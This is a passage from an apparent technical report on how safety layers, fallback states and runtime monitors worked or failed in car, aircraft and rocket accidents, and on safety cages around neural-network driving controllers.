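According to the NTSB's final report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and had more than 100 metres to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians away from a crossing.

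The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

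The collision was probably already unavoidable when the pause began. At 43 miles per hour, the car needed about 26 metres to stop with the hardest braking that Uber allowed, and it had about 22. But full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the short time that brakes take to respond. A rule that permits hard braking only when it will avoid the crash entirely loses that benefit.

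Volvo's system might have acted earlier. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system switched on, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution, though the margin is large. Uber had disabled the system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and there was no way to set which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing the radar frequency and giving the Volvo system priority. It also removed the one-second pause.

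That left the operator, who had been looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one and seldom checked whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. It also pointed to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had done without the other layers because it had an operator, but the operator was likely to become less dependable as the software improved.

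### How the layers broke down

The layers in these cases met five different fates, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| What happened to the layer | Where | Usual remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contained the fault | JetBlue's autopilot; the trim cut-off on the Lion Air flight from Bali | Investigate as if it had failed | Aircraft leave service for faults that did no lasting harm |
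| It shared the fault | Ariane's standby unit; Air France's airspeed probes | Use a different design | Two designs cost more to build and maintain |
| It was off when needed | Volvo's emergency braking; Air France's stall protection | Keep it on unless its own data are bad | It may conflict with the primary controller |
| It left the problem to an unprepared person | Air France 447; both 737 MAX crashes; the Uber operator | Training, clear information and more time | Skills and attention fade between rare emergencies |
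| It became the hazard | Qantas 72's stall protection; MCAS; probably L104 on the JetBlue flight | Check its inputs and limit its total effect | It may be absent or too weak in a real emergency |

Air France 447 appears in three rows because one failure led to the next. The probes shared a fault, so the aircraft removed its protection and left the crew to handle the problem. To find such a chain, engineers have to trace a particular fault through the design and check which layers still work afterward, because counting layers on a diagram of the aircraft would not reveal it.

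The remedies also conflict. A protection that switches off whenever its sensors disagree cannot keep pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor, as MCAS did on the Lion Air flight. The revised MCAS follows this rule. But the A330 over the Atlantic lost its stall protection under much the same rule, and its crew then stalled it. If a protection stays on after more kinds of failure, as Airbus intended with L104, the software has more functions to perform in rare conditions that are seldom tested in flight.

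Which risk is worse depends on what happens without the protection. A 737 MAX flies acceptably without MCAS in almost all conditions, so switching it off does little harm. An A330 at 35,000 feet also flies without its stall limit, but with less room for error, and its pilots had practised mostly with the limit in place. If a car's operator is inattentive, nobody is ready to take over, so an imperfect emergency brake is better than none.

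The human layer failed in three of the six cases, counting the two MAX crashes as one, and lack of time does not explain all three. The Uber operator had 0.2 seconds after the alert. The Air France crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the crew of Lion Air 610 had most of an eleven-minute flight. Neither crew correctly understood what the aircraft was doing. The off-duty pilot on the flight from Bali had no more information than the two pilots at the controls, but he did not have to fly the aircraft while thinking about the problem.

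Several of these faults had appeared before. The faulty Qantas unit had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, without an upset. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in icy cloud before Air France 447 and had flown on safely. These safe outcomes hid the weaknesses, because a contained fault looks like a minor repair. Air France had already decided to change its probes, and the first replacements reached the airline six days before the accident.

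## What should a system do after the monitor intervenes?

On Air France 447, the computers detected the faulty airspeed readings and disconnected the autopilot as designed, but this left the crew with an aircraft they could not manage. A monitor is only as useful as the state it puts the system in. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state in advance and make sure the system can still reach it after a failure.

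### Where a machine can stop

A train can usually stop safely wherever it is. On many trains, air pressure keeps the brakes released, so they engage if a hose bursts. Signals keep other trains out of the section of track a stopped train occupies. Stopping is dangerous in only a few situations, such as when the train is on fire in a tunnel.

A car can stop within seconds, but no signal stops the traffic behind it. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and another comes round the bend at 30 m/s with 80 metres of clear road ahead. If the second car starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop, so it hits the first at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). At 10 m/s on a city street, it would need about 13 metres.

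An aircraft reaches a safe state only when it lands on a runway, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away. A backup that circles in clear air only gains time, because the fuel will run out.

Even a machine bolted to a factory floor may have no harmless way to stop immediately. A robot arm that halts halfway through a lift, for example, leaves a heavy part hanging in the air. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points during a test and checking its behavior against the approved plan.

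### The minimal risk condition

The car industry usually calls a safe state a "minimal risk condition". J3016, the SAE (2021) standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request and bring the car to this condition if necessary. At level 4, the system must be able to reach this condition without help. For example, if the main power supply fails, a level 4 car can use a backup supply to park.

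The word "minimal" is misleading, because the definition sets no limit on the risk that remains. A car that stops in its lane can meet the definition as well as one that drives to a depot. The legal scholar Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, whatever its maker calls it.

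International rules leave much of this undecided. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft amendment, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it can stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

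During the drafting, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The text did not define an unsafe place, so a car that stopped in the middle of an intersection could count as a success.

### Graded fallback

A car that always brakes to a halt after a fault is easy to verify, but when the fault is minor, it doesn't use the abilities it still has. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of safe states for different kinds of failure, so that the car uses the best response its remaining equipment can support.

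| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced function, such as a lower speed | Most sensors, steering, brakes and planning | A second fault before the car has parked |
| Pull over | Enough sensing and steering to leave the lane, and a free place to stop | A collision during the manoeuvre |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic from behind, and a blocked road |

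The best response also depends on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a European glossary entry, gives the example of a car on a highway moving to the hard shoulder after a minor sensor fault. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a laser sensor, might instead stop immediately.

Peng Jun, who heads the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, described a three-level design in a video interview, 赛博对话's *彭军详解三级冗余应急机制* (2026). The main system handles normal driving, and Peng puts the chance of a problem with it at one in 10,000. If a problem occurs, a completely independent second system looks for a safe place and pulls over. If that system also fails, which Peng puts at one in a million, a third system stops the car in its lane.

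These are the company's own figures, and the published summary gives no unit for them, such as per hour, per trip or per mile. The second figure could also mean two things. If the second system fails once in every million times the car needs it, the car should make an emergency stop in its lane once in ten billion cases. If one in a million is the chance that both systems fail, the second system fails once in every hundred times the car needs it. Testing the first, stronger claim would take millions of emergencies without a failure, and the claim could hold only if the two systems shared no important weakness, such as a dirty sensor or a common power supply.

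### Cruise: leaving a safe state

A graded fallback needs a rule for choosing among its responses, and that rule can fail. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

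Cruise's software chose a response according to the type of collision, including where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and responded by clearing the lane. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic, but here it was safer to stay stopped because a person lay in front of the car. The software had no correct information about where the person was.

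A car that has just hit something should need stronger evidence to move again than it needed to stop. The drawback is that some cars will block a lane after a harmless bump until someone can check them.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. It changed the collision software so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances, and installed the update on its supervised test cars first. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* (2023) reported the company's estimate that a similar event would occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one event every two years and almost five a year. A large fleet would therefore regularly encounter a fault that few test programmes would find.

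### Waymo: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and Fortune (2025) reported that other drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars could handle dark traffic signals, which their software treats as four-way stops. Sometimes, though, the software requests confirmation from a remote worker that the car may cross, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

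A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the remote staff can answer 12 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 16, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait ten minutes. Waiting for advice is a sensible fallback for a single car that needs help, but hundreds of cars that share the same staff can lose this fallback at once, which is a common-cause failure even though no component is broken.

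One delayed car can also hold up others. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to release the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's systems treat every car separately.

Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service 55 minutes later. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on autonomously, so at most 63 required someone to retrieve the vehicle.

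The count of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The effect on emergency services is less clear. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. Its representative had earlier conceded a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

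Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, which is reasonable only if the cars rarely misjudge a dark intersection without them.

Both changes are specific to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The city's mayor had already asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A more general remedy would be for a car to clear the intersection before it waits for an answer, or to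 stay out of it until it has one.

### Rockets: destruction as the safe outcome

A rocket that veers off course soon after launch can neither stop nor continue safely. The least harmful option may be to destroy it while the debris will still fall on water or empty land. Engineers set limits on its flight before launch, and if the rocket exceeds them, explosive charges tear open its tanks.

A safety officer on the ground used to make this decision. In Aerospace America, O'Callaghan quotes a NASA manager's estimate that a person takes three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard computer takes milliseconds. A rocket flying at one kilometre per second travels three to five kilometres while the officer is deciding. The onboard system also keeps working when the rocket is out of view of ground antennas.

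Operators who depend on a link to the ground can destroy a rocket needlessly. In 2017 a safety officer ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with the rocket. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment.

Destroying a vehicle is also unsafe in some places. A Chinese Long March rocket that drifted off course in 1996 carried a termination system, but a retired US officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The rocket crashed close to a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

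On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path during its first flight with its booster and began to tumble. The onboard system issued the destruct command, and all the charges fired as expected, according to a SpaceX statement republished by Tesla Oracle. The rocket broke up only after a delay, which O'Callaghan puts at 40 seconds and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). Musk thought the denser air lower down had probably helped destroy the vehicle. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but the same delay just after launch could have let an intact rocket reach people.

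The monitor had correctly triggered the charges in time, and they had gone off, but the tanks held. Engineers can test the computer and the charges separately, but they can't test the complete sequence on a rocket they still intend to fly. Musk said the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. When the FAA (2023) closed the investigation, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX said it had improved and requalified the system, and in September it began installing a new one on the next Starship.

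### Handing control to a person

Many systems end their fallback with a request for a person to take over. The time that person needs depends on how much they have to understand. Three to five seconds may be enough for a safety officer who is already watching the rocket and has a single decision to make. A driver who has been reading must look up, find the danger, choose a response and reach the controls. Even much more time may not be enough, as was the case for the Air France crew.

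Under J3016, a level 3 system is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. At 30 m/s, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, twice the distance it needs to stop. The system therefore has to detect the problem early and keep driving in the meantime, which it may not be able to do after a serious failure.

Warnings often come late because the danger could not be detected sooner. If the sensors first detect a stationary lorry 120 metres ahead, a car at 30 m/s has to start braking within 1.5 seconds, so the system must brake by itself. Designers also delay warnings on purpose, because drivers soon ignore a system that raises many false alarms. J3016 describes a car that continues through a short stretch of hidden lane markings and requests a takeover only when the markings disappear for longer. This avoids interrupting the driver unnecessarily, but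 by the time the request comes, the car has been driving with poor information for some time.

A takeover request works as a backup only if the person can respond in time and the car can stay safe until then. The operator in the Tempe crash had no chance to respond in time. Remote workers cannot serve as a backup during a network failure or when too many cars need them at once. After the San Francisco outage, the engineering professor Missy Cummings argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

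The request also depends on the system recognising its own failure. J3016 compares a level 3 driver to someone who will notice a ringing telephone without having listened for it. But if the software mistakes a lorry for open sky, it makes no request, and a driver who has been told not to watch the road has little reason to look up. For faults of this kind, the car needs a separate monitor that can stop it without waiting for the driver or the software.

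## How well do automatic limits work in service?

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor that acts without waiting for the pilot. US Air Force pilots have flown with it since 2014. Airliners with envelope protection and cars with automatic emergency braking have also been in service long enough to have a track record, though each record supports a different kind of conclusion.

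### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Many fighter pilots die when they fly a controllable aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, and a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

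The height an F-16 needs to recover from a dive depends on how steep the dive is. At 400 knots, a 5-g pull bends the flight path into an arc with a radius of roughly 3,500 feet. With one second allowed for the roll, the aircraft loses about 800 feet before it levels out from a 30-degree dive, and about 2,400 feet from a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum height would therefore either be too low for steep dives or interrupt pilots in shallow ones.

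### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* ranks the designers' three requirements. The first, "do no harm", means that the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second, "do not interfere", means that pilots can still fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation. The third is that the system must pull up before a crash.

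The order settles conflicts between the requirements. Starting every recovery two seconds earlier would leave more room for error, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. A harder pull might save an aircraft whose recovery started too late, but it could overload the airframe. To avoid these problems, the designers have to accept that some aircraft will crash.

Real emergencies are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more needless recoveries than rescues. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year and an automatic recovery system saves one of them annually. If the system also pulled up needlessly once in 1,000 flight hours, there would be 120 needless recoveries for every rescue, some of them in close formation, and pilots would soon switch it off.

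Pilots also wanted the final say. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes an engineer from an early test programme in which pilots could always override the autopilot. The engineer said that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, and that the test team came to doubt that pilots should have total authority. The F-16 system nevertheless has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. As with any soft limit, a disoriented pilot might use the override, though an unconscious one will not.

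### The student over Arizona

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 over Arizona while the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flew another. The student passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. O'Sullivan radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in little more than three seconds at the average speed of the dive.

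The student, known by the call sign Ocho, woke to the radio calls, was confused for a second, saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. By then the aircraft was already rolling upright. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, acknowledges that the student's pull added to the recovery. O'Sullivan did not know whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft until they worked it out afterwards from the recording of the cockpit display.

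Nobody can prove that Ocho would have died without the system. But the system waits until almost the last moment at which a recovery can succeed, so a pilot who has not reacted by then has very little time left. The rule against needless interventions also makes each counted rescue more credible.

### Counting the rescues

The newest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). It comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel would fit the ground collision avoidance system to its own F-16s. The company's website has the same numbers.

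Official counts are lower, mainly because they are older. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, and the laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 and 11. In 2022 the Air Force Safety Center had a higher total of 15 people, according to *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022). The difference probably comes from three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Safety Center regards all three as rescues, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite.

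Rescues also seem to have become rarer. The system saved about ten F-16s in its first six years and two in the next six. If rescues happened at a steady rate, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of at least ten of the twelve falling in the first six years. Pilots may be flying more carefully or less often, or the published total may be out of date.

Accident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure such as flying hours, as the history of Auto GCAS shows. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study behind it had counted accidents without accounting for flying hours. When he calculated the rates, they showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated,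 not because of combat or mechanical faults.

Shapiro reports that the Air Force used past accident rates to forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The actual figures are already close to the forecast. This comparison is rough, but it makes the number of claimed rescues at least plausible. A better test would compare equipped F-16s with the older ones that received the system years later, though the two groups might have flown different missions with pilots of different experience.

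The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this type. This is a claim about what the system should be able to do, and the rescues alone cannot confirm it, because they don't include crashes the system failed to prevent. Flight tests give it some support, with 1,670 automatic recoveries recorded by 2010 without a failure. That would justify 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 550 recoveries fail, but only under conditions like those in the tests.

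### A crash it did not prevent

On 6 May 2023, an F-16C equipped with Auto GCAS took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into thick cloud. Eleven seconds later it lost part of its electrical power. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that Auto GCAS reported a failure at that moment, which also disabled a related function that lets a disoriented pilot request an automatic recovery.

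The main horizon display became unreliable but kept moving and gave no failure warning. The pilot compared it with the standby display, could not reconcile the two and lost track of which way was up. By the time the aircraft came out of the cloud, it was too low and too steep to recover. The pilot ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off, and suffered minor injuries.

Auto GCAS is designed for this kind of emergency, but the electrical fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled the system. This was a common-cause failure but not a latent one, because the aircraft had indicated that the system was down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) adds that the radio also failed, so nobody outside the aircraft could help. Investigators never found the cause of the power loss.

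### Needless recoveries and changed habits

The published counts cover only rescues, so they don't show how often Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily. Interviews with pilots give indirect evidence. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which followed F-16 pilots through the first year, found that they generally trusted the system while keeping a healthy scepticism, and tended to blame its faults on hardware. Pilots would probably have trusted it less if it had often interrupted them, but interviews can't establish how often it did.

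The interviews also raised the possibility that a display cue warning of an approaching recovery would change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see exactly when the system will act could start to treat that point as the normal limit and fly closer to the ground. This more aggressive flying would offset some of the safety benefit. It would also lead to more rescues, so counting rescues would make the change look like a success.

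### Airliners with and without envelope protection

Airliners make enough flights for accident rates to be meaningful. Airbus regularly publishes statistics that sort jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic displays and computers that manage the route, and the fourth added fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. The limits on bank and angle of attack should mainly prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus has reported that the rate of fatal accidents of this kind fell by at least three-quarters between the third and fourth generations.

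It is harder to tell how much of that fall the limits caused. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average and have better computers and displays, and the airlines that fly them may differ in training and maintenance from those that fly older types. The group also includes the Boeing 777, which has soft limits, so the comparison cannot show whether hard limits work better. Airbus has a commercial interest in the answer, though the accidents are public.

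Small accident counts add more uncertainty. If a group of aircraft has three fatal loss-of-control accidents in a decade, its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from less than one to almost nine per decade.

One way to separate the effect of the limits from other factors is to check whether they were active in the accidents that occurred. Air France 447 and an AirAsia A320 that crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014 both stalled in alternate law, without the angle-of-attack limit. Airbus aircraft spend nearly all their time in normal law, which includes the limit, so two stalls in the rare periods without it suggest that the limit helps prevent stalls. The evidence is imperfect because the faults that remove the limit also distract and confuse the crew.

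Sorting aircraft by generation can also hide harm caused by automatic functions. The Boeing 737 MAX has conventional controls, so its two crashes count toward the group without full envelope protection, even though an automatic function, MCAS, pushed the nose down in both.

### Emergency braking in cars

Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare similar vehicles with and without a protective system. Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to detect an obstacle, and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers working with the US road safety regulator, published a study of about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023.

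Such studies must account for how much each car is driven, which crash records don't show. The researchers therefore compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. Emergency braking should prevent the first kind of crash, while the second depends mostly on how much the car is on the road. Suppose cars without the system hit 1,000 vehicles in front and were hit from behind 1,000 times, while equipped cars hit 500 and were hit from behind 1,000 times. The system would appear to have halved the crashes it was meant to prevent.

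The real result was close to that. Equipped cars from model years 2015 to 2017 had 46 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and those from 2021 to 2023 had 52 per cent fewer.

These figures could be too high for two reasons. Sudden automatic braking might cause more cars to be hit from behind. If it raised that number by 10 per cent, an apparent reduction of 50 per cent would really be 45 per cent. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy the system when it was an optional extra. They would hit fewer cars anyway but be hit about as often as anyone else, so the method would attribute some of the effect of their caution to the brakes. Adjusting for a driver's age or the type of road can remove only part of this difference.

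The benefit for people outside cars is much smaller. The 2025 study found only 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others not in a vehicle. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a larger reduction in pedestrian crashes, about 27 per cent, but no measurable benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, so the average reduction in crashes probably overstates the reduction in deaths.

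The car studies give the best estimate of an average effect, but they cannot identify which drivers the brakes saved. The F-16 recordings show in detail how particular pilots survived, but not what share of crashes the system prevents. The 98 per cent claimed for Auto GCAS is therefore not comparable with the 52 per cent measured for cars. A study like the one on cars would be impossible for the F-16, because Auto GCAS saves only about one a year.

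All three kinds of limit mainly supervise people, which helps them work because the person and the protection seldom fail for the same reason. For example, a pilot can faint without affecting the terrain map, and a driver can look at a phone without affecting the radar. Osan was an exception because the pilot depended on the same electrical supply as the protection. A computer that drives or flies with the same sensors as its monitor always has that kind of dependence.

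## Can a safety cage contain a learned controller?

In 2011 Heckemann and colleagues suggested putting safety cages around adaptive driving software that nobody could fully verify. The car's sensors would track its surroundings, and fixed rules would limit the software's commands whenever the situation became dangerous. Eight years later Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks in a driving simulator (*Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*). The cages prevented every crash, but the simulator supplied the distance to the next car. A real car has to measure that distance, often with another neural network, and most of the difficulty is in that measurement.

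### Two cages for a car in traffic

The networks had to follow another car along a motorway at a gap of two seconds. Each network received four numbers, including its own car's speed and headway, which is the time the car would need to cover the gap at that speed. It then output one number that set the accelerator or the brake. The networks had learned by imitating the simulator's built-in driver, from two hours of driving on dry roads.

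One cage monitored the headway. The other monitored the time to collision, which is the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed. Each cage set a minimum amount of braking, and the car applied the larger of the two unless the network was already braking harder. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, give the thresholds:

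| Minimum braking | Headway cage | Time-to-collision cage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Half | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

Between these points the minimum rises steadily, except that the headway cage starts at 20 per cent.

The two cages guard against different dangers. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with 24 metres between them, the gap isn't closing, so the time-to-collision cage doesn't intervene. The headway cage requires 70 per cent braking, because the headway is only 0.8 seconds. If the car ahead is 45 metres away and standing still, the time-to-collision cage requires 50 per cent braking and the headway cage only 25 per cent.

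Kuutti and colleagues tested each network for ten hours on roads with varying grip. About once an hour the car ahead braked hard, which it had never done in the training data. A network with three layers of 50 neurons handled every emergency, and the cages never intervened. A deliberately weak network, with one layer of ten neurons, started to brake in some of these emergencies and then accelerated into the car ahead. It crashed six times without the cages and never with them. The cages overrode it for 14.4 seconds in ten hours.

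The ten hours of tests included only about ten emergencies, so even with no crashes, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. The thresholds also suit the traffic in the tests, where the car ahead never drove slower than 17 m/s. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a stationary one, the network neither brakes nor accelerates, and the brakes can manage 6 m/s². The car needs 75 metres to stop, but at that distance the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, and the cage is only beginning to require braking. The car would hit the stationary one at about 18.5 m/s (67 km/h) with both cages working as designed. Thresholds derived from the stopping distance would prevent this, but the cages would intervene earlier.

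### Learning inside a cage

Each intervention also provides an example of a mistake by the network and a safer command. Kuutti and colleagues added the cage's interventions on the weak network to that network's training data, with the cage's braking as the correct answer, and trained it further. In another ten hours of driving, the number of overridden commands fell from 360 to 198, and the shortest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds. A human expert could have labelled the same situations, but at greater cost.

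The 2021 study used reinforcement learning, with the cages acting as a shield from the start. Early in training the network's actions are largely random, which is dangerous in a real car. A shield can remove unsafe actions from the available choices, but these cages replaced an unsafe action after the network had chosen it. The network received the most reward for keeping a two-second headway and a small penalty whenever it breached a cage.

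The larger network crashed 30 times while learning without cages, but it never crashed and learned faster with them. Kuutti and colleagues then tested the networks with the cages switched off. The larger network drove safely whether or not it had trained with cages. A small network trained without cages crashed in all 120 tests, while the same network trained with cages crashed in none. That network also avoided crashes when a second program controlled the car ahead and learned to provoke them, although the gaps between the cars became shorter.

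Training with a shield can also produce a network that is unsafe without it. Suppose the reward is for arriving early, and the shield brakes at the last safe moment without any penalty. Driving at full speed until the shield intervenes then earns the most reward, so training does not encourage the network to brake by itself. If someone later removes the shield, the car will crash at the first obstacle. The pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained only on safe replacement commands likewise did not learn to stay safe by themselves. A shielded network may also never encounter a dangerous state, and so never learn to recover from one.

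The networks in the 2021 study had little incentive to rely on the cages, because a short headway earned less reward even without the penalty. A task that rewards speed would be a harder test.

A network that relies on its shield is dangerous even if the shield stays on, because each use is another chance for the shield to fail. A shield that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail about once in 830 years if the network triggered it once a month, but about once in 100 days if the network used it as an ordinary brake, 100 times a day. Developers therefore need to measure how often a network triggers its shield, and to test the network in simulation with the shield off, even if they never intend to remove it from the car.

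### Isolating the network

A cage cannot act if the network's software crashes the computer that both run on. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines that separate the network from the cage on a single chip. The network runs under Linux in one partition, and the monitor, the backup controller and the motor commands are in another. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both operating systems, keeps the partitions apart, and the network can only pass proposed commands across. The separation matters because software for neural networks is large and open to attack, and its timing is unpredictable because the hardware is designed for good average speed rather than guaranteed speed.

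The first machine balances a pendulum and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor therefore also checks that new commands keep arriving, so that the backup can take over if they don't. However, it checks only the pendulum's present state and does not predict the next one, so the usual Simplex proof does not apply. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but accepted the risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

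The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor and can reach about 3 m/s. Its monitor uses only lidar. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person releases it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor, with the monitor limiting its speed near the walls. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

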